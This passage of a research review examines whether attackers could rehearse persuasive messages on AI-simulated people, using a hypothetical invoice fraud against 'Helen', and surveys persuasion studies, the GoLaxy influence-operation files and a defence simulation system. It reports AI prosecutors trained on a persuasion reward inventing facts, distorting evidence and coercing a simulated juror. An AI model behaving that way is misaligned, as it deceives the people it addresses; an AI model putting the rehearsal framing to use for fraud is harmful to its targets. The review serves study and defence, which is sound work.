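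The models in HugAgent predicted that people would change their minds less than they did, so an attacker who rehearsed on them might discard a message that would have worked. He would never discover the mistake, because he would not send the message.

The thief could easily allow for some of these biases once researchers have published them, for example by marking down every pushy message or having the model compare two messages at a time. But Chen's attempt to correct his simulated customers shows the limits of such adjustments. The thief could know that simulated people refuse too rarely without knowing whether Helen would refuse.

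## Persuaders trained or tested on simulated people

An attacker can use a simulated target's reactions to train the persuader itself, as well as to choose between finished messages. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, and training adjusts its weights to make replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If the score is how much the simulated target changes its mind, training produces a persuader that can also talk to people it has never practised on. Researchers have built several such persuaders and have mostly tested them on other language models.

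### A reward for changing the target's mind

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained two models with 3 billion weights each to argue for claims on controversial topics. The simulated target was a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which started out disagreeing and did not represent anyone in particular. After each exchange it rated its agreement with the claim, and with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4. These two ratings gave its attitude:

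attitude = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) ÷ 8

A simulated target that agrees with everything stays at 0.5, so the persuader gains nothing from language models' tendency to agree indiscriminately. The main reward for a turn is the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the simulated target covers. Moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. A turn that backfires earns a negative reward.

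ToMAP stands for "Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader", after the psychologists' term for working out what others think. Before each turn, the persuader lists three objections the simulated target might hold. A separate classifier uses the conversation to estimate how strongly the target believes each one, and the persuader receives these estimates before it writes.

The table shows how many points out of 100 each persuader moved three simulated targets over three turns, averaged over three collections of topics. "Reward only" means training without the objections.

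| Persuader | Qwen2.5 (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reward only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reward only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Both persuaders more than doubled their effect on the model they had trained against. Averaged over all three models, the Qwen version beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, by 39%. But training barely improved it against Phi-4, and training on the reward alone made it worse there than no training. The Llama version kept its gains against all three. So gains can fail to transfer even between two language models, and an attacker who had practised only on the model in the first column would not have known whether his persuader's gains would carry over to others.

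A Qwen persuader that had only the list of objections moved the training target by 11.9 points. Adding estimates of the other side's beliefs raised this to 19.2, and replacing those estimates with the simulated target's actual ratings raised it only to 19.4. An attacker would presumably also do better if he knew which of Helen's objections were firm. But the classifier learned from a language model that will answer any number of questions about its beliefs, and Helen will not answer so many questions from a thief.

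The only people who took part in the study were experts who read 100 of the conversations and judged the simulated target's final position. Their judgments agreed with the target's own rating 78% of the time, so its ratings mostly fit what it wrote. Han, Liu and You did not test whether ToMAP's arguments would persuade a person.

Other projects have varied the simulated people that persuaders practice on. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) distinguishes several reasons for resisting persuasion, such as an entrenched belief, a threat to one's identity or a dislike of being pushed, and reports that its persuader also worked on models it had not trained with. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on simulated users and tests them on nine others. It warns that nobody has yet tested transfer to people, and that simulators from different model families may share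 the same biases. If they do, testing on nine simulated users provides little more evidence than testing on one.

### What the persuaders learned to do

ToMAP's persuader came to use more common ground, concessions and early rebuttals, and fewer appeals to authority. It learned these harmless-sounding tactics from a reward that measured only how far the other side moved and some aspects of formatting and writing quality, such as repetition. On open topics like these, it is also hard to check whether a persuader's facts are real.

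In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by using 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor and was instructed to be honest. A larger model played a juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

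Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor, and from 37 to 86 for another. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial grew by more than a quarter. The number of invented facts grew more than fourfold, from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also increasingly distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe, for instance by announcing that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

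The juror's instructions probably encouraged this, because they said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The juror therefore had little reason to question a video camera in a trial from 1913 or earlier. To that extent the prosecutors had over-optimised for this juror, and Helen, who can telephone the supplier, would be harder to fool. But the model's habit of inventing facts also carried over to selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice.

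Honest methods could also have earned a high reward. Over 8,800 simulated trials, Wei and colleagues found that distortion, invention and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a belief in guilt, but logical argument was also associated with it. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies. Not every invention was a deliberate lie. When the researchers asked the prosecutors whether invented claims were facts of the case, the trained models accepted more of them as true than the untrained models did.

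They then tried several remedies:

- Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use by 6% and 14% in the two models before training. Examples of clean arguments reduced it further, but the effect faded once training for persuasion began.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy cut their number by 57% and 55%. Combined with the list and clean examples from a stronger model, the penalty cut it by 72% and 61%.
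- Training the prosecutors to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, and they went on inventing about as much as before.

With the combined remedy, the prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by 31% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% without penalties, though the starting models differed. The penalty worked better against coercion than against falsehood. The AI judge that imposed the penalties also counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutors could have learned only to avoid what it recognised. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, some of them involving penalised models, which makes this less likely.

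An attacker would leave the penalty out. The finding matters more to a company that trains a sales agent on simulated customers, because the company could produce a manipulative agent without meaning to.

### Adapting to a simulated person

The jurors and ToMAP's practice partners had opinions but hardly any personality for a persuader to exploit. In *Ψ-Bench* (Psi-Bench), Han, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated client a profile with personality traits and a way of speaking, and hid the profile from the persuader. Ten models had three rounds to change a client's opinion, offer counselling, or get the client to agree to an everyday request such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and scored the conversations on nine-point scales.

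Most models argued well, but the best of them, GPT-5.1, averaged only 5.8 for its effect on the client. When the persuaders could read the profile, their effect rose by 18% on average. Han, Du and colleagues also gave two of the models the wrong profile, choosing the one least like the client's:

| Persuader | No profile | Wrong profile | Right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.74 | 4.80 |
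| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.47 | 4.56 | 5.30 |

The gain therefore came from information about the right client, not from having more text. But the client was acting out the same profile the persuader had read. A profile of Helen compiled from her mail would be incomplete, so 18% is probably more than an attacker could expect from the same method.

An attacker might get some of this benefit without the target's mail. A small model that inferred the simulated client's profile during the conversation raised the persuaders' effect by 9%, about half of what the full profile achieved. If real people reveal as much about themselves this quickly, a persuader who adapts during the conversation has less to gain from rehearsing.

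In one part of the study, five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated a persuader, which then debated simulated clients built from those profiles. The persuader's effects on the people and on their simulations had a correlation of 0.45. This is encouraging for an attacker, but with at most 50 pairs of conversations, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.65. Some topics may also be easier to win than others regardless of who is debating, which would produce a correlation even if the profiles were useless. The scores also came from the AI judge, not from measuring changes in the five people's beliefs.

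### From simulated people to real ones

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, came closer to a full rehearsal, though with a group rather than one person. They first used 15,000 simulated interactions to compare seven strategies for encouraging greener behaviour. They kept four: picturing one's future self, moral appeals, concrete advice, and a "freestyle" version in which the chatbot chose its approach. They then tried these on about 1,200 Americans, on simulated copies built from the same people's details, and on 1,200 invented personas. Everyone either read a fixed text or talked to a chatbot, and one version of the chatbot began by asking about the person.

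Belief in climate change, support for climate policy and the intention to act tended to rise in all three groups, but by different amounts. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the intention to act rose by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale among the real people, 10.7 among their copies and 18.7 among the invented personas. Support for climate policy rose by 1.4, 5.0 and 10.1 points. Using real people's details thus made the simulation more realistic, but it still exaggerated the effect several times over.

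The simulations also showed a change where there should have been none. Before and after the conversation, participants reported how much single-use plastic they had used. Human participants gave nearly the same answer both times, as expected, since a conversation cannot change what they did last month. Both simulated groups reported using much less the second time.

An attacker would need simulated personas to rank strategies correctly more than to predict the direction of their effects, and the invented personas ranked them badly. Across the four strategies, the personas' change in climate belief correlated with people's at −0.89, so the strategies that moved the personas most tended to move people least. However, four strategies are far too few to establish a reversal, and their effects on people hardly differed, which left little to rank. Doudkin and colleagues also did not test the three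 discarded strategies on people, so the simulated round may have picked the best four or the worst four.

A persuader can avoid the problem by learning from real people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, with mixed results.

### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have tested messages on a model of a consenting person and then tried the winning one on that person. The closest is *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), a study of 301 young adult smokers. Digital twins were given seven of a person's ratings of messages about quitting and used to predict three others. Their predictions were exactly right 45% to 49% of the time, compared with at most 39% for models without those ratings.

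That is a real gain, but knowing from seven ratings how high someone tends to rate would be enough to improve the predictions, without helping anyone choose between messages. Han, Devkota and colleagues also did not use a twin to pick a new message and then send that message to the twin's owner.

Studies that test several versions on a twin have a different gap. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the full records of people from the Columbia mega-study and asked it to predict each person's choice with and without a default option. The twins' estimates of the default's average effect were substantially biased. Nobody could check both predictions for any one person, because each participant had seen only one version.

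A randomised trial can get round this by comparing groups. Volunteers would agree to let researchers model them from their messages, and to receive some persuasive requests over the following months without knowing when. The requests should be honest and harmless, such as giving part of a study payment to charity. All participants would share one pool of perhaps a hundred prepared messages, so that only the choice of message differed. Chance would then decide who chooses for each person:

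- the person's own model;
- another participant's model, built in the same way;
- a crowd model trained on how other people had responded to the same pool;
- a random draw.

Software would send the message and record whether the person gave money. Neither the participants nor the researchers analysing the results would know which method had chosen each message.

The design depends on comparing a person's own model with another participant's. Both share the base model's general knowledge of people and its tendency to agree too readily, so any difference must come from information about the individual. In one of the mega-study's experiments, reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins' ratings of privacy violations barely correlated with those of their own humans, yet on average the twins ranked six scenarios much as people did (0.88). Such a twin could pick a good message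 for its owner without containing any information about her, so success without the comparison would prove little.

Comparing the personal models with the crowd model shows whether an attacker needs the personal data. The crowd model has to be strong, because a weak one would make the personal models look better than they are. A panel of simulated personas might be too weak, since Jung and An cite a study in which a panel of ten ranked headlines worse than a single prompt about a generic reader. Recorded responses from real people would be a fairer comparison.

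If a person's own model beat another participant's but only matched the crowd model, it would have captured something personal, but nothing of practical use to an attacker with good general knowledge. If it beat both, the central claim about rehearsal would hold, at least for honest requests to volunteers. The researchers could also add a group for whom the personal model searched a thousand messages instead of a hundred. Worse results in that group would be direct evidence of over-optimisation.

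Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people give money after the crowd model's choice. Detecting a rise to 25% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 21%, the size of the advantage in the invented example of Helen's thief, takes more than 25,000. A trial of ordinary size could therefore rule out a large benefit from rehearsal, but not a small one that would still be profitable on a £400,000 invoice. Sending each person several unrelated requests, each chosen by a different method, would somewhat reduce the number of people needed, but early requests might make people warier of later ones.

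Before contacting anyone, the researchers could check how often two people's models lead to the same choice of message from the pool. The mega-study's twins were much more alike than the people they represented, so the choices might nearly always match. In that case, a personal model could add almost nothing to the choice.

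## What trials on people show about personalised persuasion

Many trials on people have tested whether a persuader does better with some information about the person, which is a simpler question than the one above. If a few facts about someone make a message much more effective, sizeable person-specific effects must exist, and a model of Helen could be more useful than a crowd model. If the facts add little, the effects are small or the persuader failed to find them.

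### Messages matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with a total of 1,788 people. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as outgoing and quiet people, and participants said which they found more effective. Extraverts tended to favour the extravert version. Openness to experience showed a similar pattern, but agreeableness never made a detectable difference. Across all seven studies, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

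Most of these studies compared an advertisement that fitted the reader with one that fitted badly, so the badly fitted one may have caused the difference. The last study used a generic advertisement for comparison instead. Matz and colleagues re-recruited 297 earlier participants whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for their most pronounced trait. Among the advertisements people saw first, the personalised ones for a weekend in Rome were rated 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and people who saw them said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of Nike sneakers, the differences could easily be due to chance.

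No group in that study read an advertisement written for somebody else's trait, and in the paper's examples the personalised versions are longer than the generic one. The Rome result may therefore be partly due to length or liveliness. Matz and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, but it wrote a sentence for each trait, so they went back to one trait per person.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, more carefully isolated the effect of matching a message to the person. They showed ten real political advertisements from Facebook to 440 people and later to another 804, and used a language model to score how much each advertisement would appeal to people high in openness. Readers rated an advertisement as more persuasive the closer its score was to their own openness, even after the analysis allowed for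 some readers being easier to please and some advertisements being better. These ratings don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

Live debates produced a larger benefit. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, with 150 debates in each condition. Some of the human and AI opponents were given basic demographic details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which may have been due to chance. The details did not detectably help human debaters and may have hurt them.

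An attacker would want to compare GPT-4 with and without the personal details, since he can use AI either way. The two figures imply that the details raised the odds by about 50%, though with so few debates the true increase could be close to zero or more than twice as large.

### Larger trials found smaller gains

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a trial with 8,587 Americans, much like the comparison proposed above for rehearsal. GPT-4 wrote a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. For some readers, GPT-4 had between one and nine correct details about them, such as age, religion and party. For others, it had incorrect details or none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for its position, compared with no message.

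| Issue | Correct details | Incorrect details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, messages with correct details beat those with incorrect ones by nearly five points, so the details made a difference. But the generic message did better than both. If the trial had compared only the first two, personalisation would have appeared to work.

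On average, messages with correct details did not differ significantly from either of the other kinds. Given the margin of error, any average benefit over the generic message is unlikely to be more than about one point. Using more details did not clearly help either, since the gain of 0.13 points per detail may be due to chance.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may depend more on the issue than on the reader. They also suggest that GPT-4 may reduce each group to its most common view and so write in stereotypes, as the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study tended to do. If stereotyping was the problem, a model built from a person's own messages might do better than one given a list of demographic facts.

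Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected that such simple facts could hardly have produced any other result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that richer data might help, but found the objection puzzling because decades of political science link these facts to people's attitudes, and campaigns can actually obtain them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

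The largest of these trials compared personal data with other ways of making a persuader stronger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, on a set of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- putting the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the prompt;
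- fine-tuning the persuader on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts;
- giving all of this to a reward model that chose between possible replies.

Personal data added 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale of agreement, and never more than 1 point with any method in any of the studies. Other changes achieved much more:

| Change to the persuader | Gain in points |
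|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This comes close to rehearsal, because the persuader was in effect testing its replies on a model of a crowd first. The gain of 2.3 points shows that such practice can transfer to real people.

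The gain was only about 0.6 points with models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be because those models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The thief's forty versions may be too similar as well.

### Advertisements and heart rates

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared advertisements written by AI with advertisements written by human experts. In the first study, both wrote for a particular personality trait, and 400 participants with matching traits chose the AI versions 51.1% of the time, almost an even split. In the second, the advertisements used general appeals such as authority or scarcity and no personal data, and 800 participants chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time. Both studies compared AI with human writers, so neither shows how much an advertisement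 gained from being tailored to its reader. The second study also included pictures, which may account for part of the AI's lead.

A persuader can also use information that the person gives off during the conversation. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupils. Participants did not know this during the first two of their four conversations, in which they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without them. Over all four, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

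These differences are large for such a small study, but the measurements may not have caused them. When the chatbot had the measurements, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and Wei and colleagues removed the measurements and instructions together. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which might persuade people whatever their heart rate. Giving the chatbot another participant's heart rate, with the same instructions, would have tested whether the person's own measurements made a difference.

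Even if the measurements did help a persuader, it would be in a live conversation. The thief has Helen's mail, but he can't predict from it how her heart rate will change when his request arrives.

### Why a few traits give only a loose bound

The persuaders in these trials knew little about each person beyond one personality trait, a handful of demographic facts, or a short statement of the person's opinion. None had years of the person's messages, and nobody first checked whether the information could predict how that person would react. A small benefit from such data therefore doesn't show that person-specific effects are small.

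In the invented example of Helen's thief, a perfect personal model added 1 point to the gain from a perfect crowd model if the person-specific part of her reactions was the smaller one, and 2 points if it was the larger. A personal model that correlates at only 0.2 with that part would add just under 0.05 points in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, and the two cases would be hard to distinguish in a trial.

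Trials that use conversation may also understate the value of data collected beforehand, because a chatbot can learn about people from their replies during the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average in the 76,977-person study. The thief writes once and can't adjust, so such data might be worth more to him. But the trial of single messages by Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear benefit from personal data either.

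In other respects, the trials make personalisation look more effective than it would be in a real attack. Participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, so the persuader had largely correct information, and they had agreed to read or discuss the persuader's messages. An attacker has to infer the target's traits from an archive that wasn't created for that purpose, while the target is trying to work.

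Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) drew on the UK AI Security Institute's randomised trials with almost 100,000 people. Many of them presumably took part in the study of 707 issues, which the institute helped to run. Leading models raised agreement by 12 to 16 points. Gausen argued that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's answers, but that an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already think and the context.

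If people differ only in how easy they are to persuade, knowing this about them helps an attacker choose victims but not messages. The trials provide much less evidence that different arguments work on different people.

### How AI beat expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured what a persuader can achieve through general skill. In three of their four experiments, British adults discussed a policy by text message with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI, instructed to rely on information, moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament.

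The AI led elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

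The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

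The researchers offer three explanations for why more claims persuade, and their data do not support any one over the others. One is that a long list is more likely to include the argument to which a particular person is most receptive. If so, the AI's long replies did the job of a personal model without using any information about the person. A personal model would then be more useful to someone limited to one short message, who would have to pick the right argument in advance. The thief is in that position, because an invoice request with 37 supporting claims would look very odd.

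*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference of g = 0.02, or one fiftieth of a standard deviation. That is indistinguishable from zero, but the results varied between comparisons far more than chance would explain.

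Much of the contradiction probably arises because the expert trials were later and used much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, five months before the first expert trial began. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The format also differed. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message, usually of fewer than 200 words, so the AI had little chance to say more than a human writer. The slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters, which suggests that even a newer model would have lost most of its lead if both sides had written the same amount. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, model and subject together, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five effects from 12 comparisons, and the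 same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so their analysis is weak evidence for any one cause.

Only one of the seven studies, the debate trial by Salvi and colleagues, personalised its messages. The average of 0.02 is therefore very weak evidence about the value of personal data.

### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Most of these trials measured opinions, but the thief wants Helen to make a payment. The fourth of the expert trials measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

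About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on opinion in the earlier experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would matter to a political campaign, but a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the target approves the payment.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, directly compared AI persuasion's effects on opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for real petitions, and participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and e-mail address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

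The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, only correlations above about 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. But giving information about the issue, the best strategy for changing opinions, was the worst for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act.

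An attacker who scores messages by how much the simulated Helen comes to agree with him could therefore choose the wrong one. He might also gain less from the search, because the eight strategies differed much less in their effect on signing than on opinions. Even so, the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies would be valuable to someone asking for £400,000.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures they produced came mainly from people who already had. Helen's case resembles the second group. She already pays suppliers every week, so the thief only has to make his request look like another routine payment, without changing her mind about anything. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus also commits a person to much less than paying a false invoice does, and nobody in these trials had been trained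 to refuse.

The trials that tailored messages to the individual measured opinions, ratings or hypothetical prices. Matz and colleagues came closest to measuring action, by asking what people would pay. In their preregistered study of 320 people, messages that matched the reader's personality or politics got higher ratings but had no detectable effect on how much people said they would spend on a phone or donate to a politician.

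## What is known of real use

No published case shows someone rehearsing an attack on a model of a named person and then contacting that person. The public record does contain each step separately: profiling (collecting facts about a named person), simulation, rehearsal and contact.

The strongest evidence comes from the internal files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells tools for monitoring and steering public opinion. Volkova's *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment* describes defence software that tests messages on simulated populations. The CIA chatbot mentioned earlier plays named foreign leaders. Knostic, a security firm, has published a small demonstration. The weakest item is a congresswoman's statement, offered without evidence, that China has a digital twin of every member of Congress.

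| Case | Profiling | Simulation | Rehearsal | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy files | Named people | None found | Proposed, on a simulated society | Through fake accounts |
| Volkova's system | Groups | Types of people | On simulated groups | Not reported |
| CIA chatbot | Named leaders | Named leaders | Not reported | Not reported |
| Knostic's demonstration | One person | One person | A few conversations | Not reported |
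| Claim about Congress | Alleged | Alleged | Not alleged | Unclear |

### The GoLaxy files

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal papers, nearly all in Chinese. He and his colleague Brett Benson later posted the papers online. GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes all 117 as Republicans.

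The files give more detail about Hong Kong. A team working with GoLaxy aimed to profile 200,000 of the territory's roughly 750,000 Twitter users by sex, age, occupation, location and education. GoLaxy itself was already monitoring 180,000 accounts, from which it picked out more than 3,000 people involved in the dispute over the 2020 national security law and over 100 opinion leaders. A March 2024 specification lists what an analyst should see about an important person, including career, relatives, contacts, favourite topics and usual hours online. Such a profile might help an analyst decide how to approach someone, but it does not simulate how that person would reply to a message.

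GoLaxy's main product, GoPro (also called the "Smart Propaganda System"), also writes messages. According to the script for a briefing, apparently from 2020, the system could continue a text, take the audience's habits and tastes into account, and reword a draft in several ways. By then the team had built several hundred humanlike fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram to post the results.

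GoPro's multiple versions of a message were probably meant to hide that one operator ran all the accounts. Someone rehearsing an attack would also start with several versions. The files include rules for how often an account may post, comment or click "like", but their searchable text describes no step in which the system compares versions by their predicted effect on a reader.

The fake accounts, which The Record calls "digital doubles", are meant to meet the target and win their trust. Citing the Yomiuri Shimbun, Taipei Times (2025) reported that the company analysed influential people's values, psychology and dialect and then invented a character with similar traits. Press reports can make this work sound closer to rehearsal than it is, because in rehearsal the attacker talks to a personal user model that the target never sees.

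One undated research proposal does describe a kind of rehearsal. It proposes simulating the effects of propaganda in a "multi-agent parallel society" and holding exercises on a "mirror battlefield". It also lists modelling users' behaviour and analysing psychological weaknesses among its research topics. Someone could combine these to rehearse manipulating individuals, but the proposal is for simulating a society. The newest project in its table of American research dates from September 2017, so it may have been written before language models could play a person convincingly.

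Nothing in the archive's searchable text shows anyone trying candidate messages on a simulation of a named person, but many of the pages have no searchable text and could contain such evidence. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson summarise the archive as showing how the company harvests data, builds "precision profiles" and spreads propaganda. Their summary does not mention simulated targets.

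The evidence of contact is better, though it is also disputed. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the two researchers wrote that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to expand into the United States. One of the files, a weekly report on Taiwan's election campaign dated 1 December 2023, counts 634,448 posts and reactions and advises mobilising online commenters against the ruling party's claim that the opposition was selling out Taiwan. It analyses parties and their supporters, but doesn't suggest how to persuade any particular voter.

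Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as one of many companies in a large Chinese market for managing public opinion. She reports that the fake accounts identified in its files are at an early stage and don't yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully automatic systems are still mostly in testing, and most of the industry's products depend on human operators. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One that it is unclear whether AI increases the impact of such operations.

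GoLaxy denied the findings and told the New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". The company also maintains that it has no affiliation with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). The first statement does not rule out profiles compiled from public posts, which is how the researchers think the company made them. The second is harder to reconcile with the briefing script, in which the team reports that the Ministry of State Security and military units already use parts of GoPro. Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy has publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. Goldstein told The Record that pages vanished from the company's website after the Times asked for comment, including a whole section on its government relationships.

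### The claim about Congress

In July 2026, Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, told a conference held by The Hill that "the Chinese government has already deployed digital twins of every member of Congress" and that it was using data it had harvested. Her words circulated in posts such as *GOP Rep* (C0RI0LANUS, 2026) on the Drudge Retort. Garely, who took the possibility seriously, reported that Cammack offered no evidence and that most of the media ignored her.

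Cammack may have seen intelligence that she could not discuss, but she was also campaigning on a related issue. *Cammack says there is 'absolutely' foreign interference on Capitol Hill* (Green, 2026) reported two days later that she wanted to change House rules to make background checks compulsory for staff. This gave her a reason to stress the danger, but it doesn't make her claim false.

It is also unclear what she meant by "deployed". An operator would keep a practice model private, but would use a fake account imitating a politician in public. The closest public evidence for her claim is the GoLaxy files, which contain profiles of about a fifth of the 535 members of Congress but show no sign of models that simulate their replies. Academics have already simulated members of Congress from their posts, so China could have built such models, but the claim needs evidence that it did.

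### Testing messages on simulated populations

Volkova's system comes much closer to the rehearsal loop, and her account of it is public. She developed it to help defence planners counter hostile propaganda and deter adversaries. It works in five stages:

1. It creates simulated people from psychological profiles, cultural backgrounds, cognitive biases and the customs of a given platform, using models trained on social-media posts, surveys and similar data.
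2. It writes first drafts of messages to suit the planner's goal and audience.
3. AI agents rework the drafts, with some agents attacking them and others detecting or resisting the attack, and the system releases the results to simulated individuals, communities and populations.
4. Further agents assess how the simulated people respond, with the adversary's messages also in play.
5. The planner sees the changes in opinion, emotion, engagement and spread, and refines the strategy.

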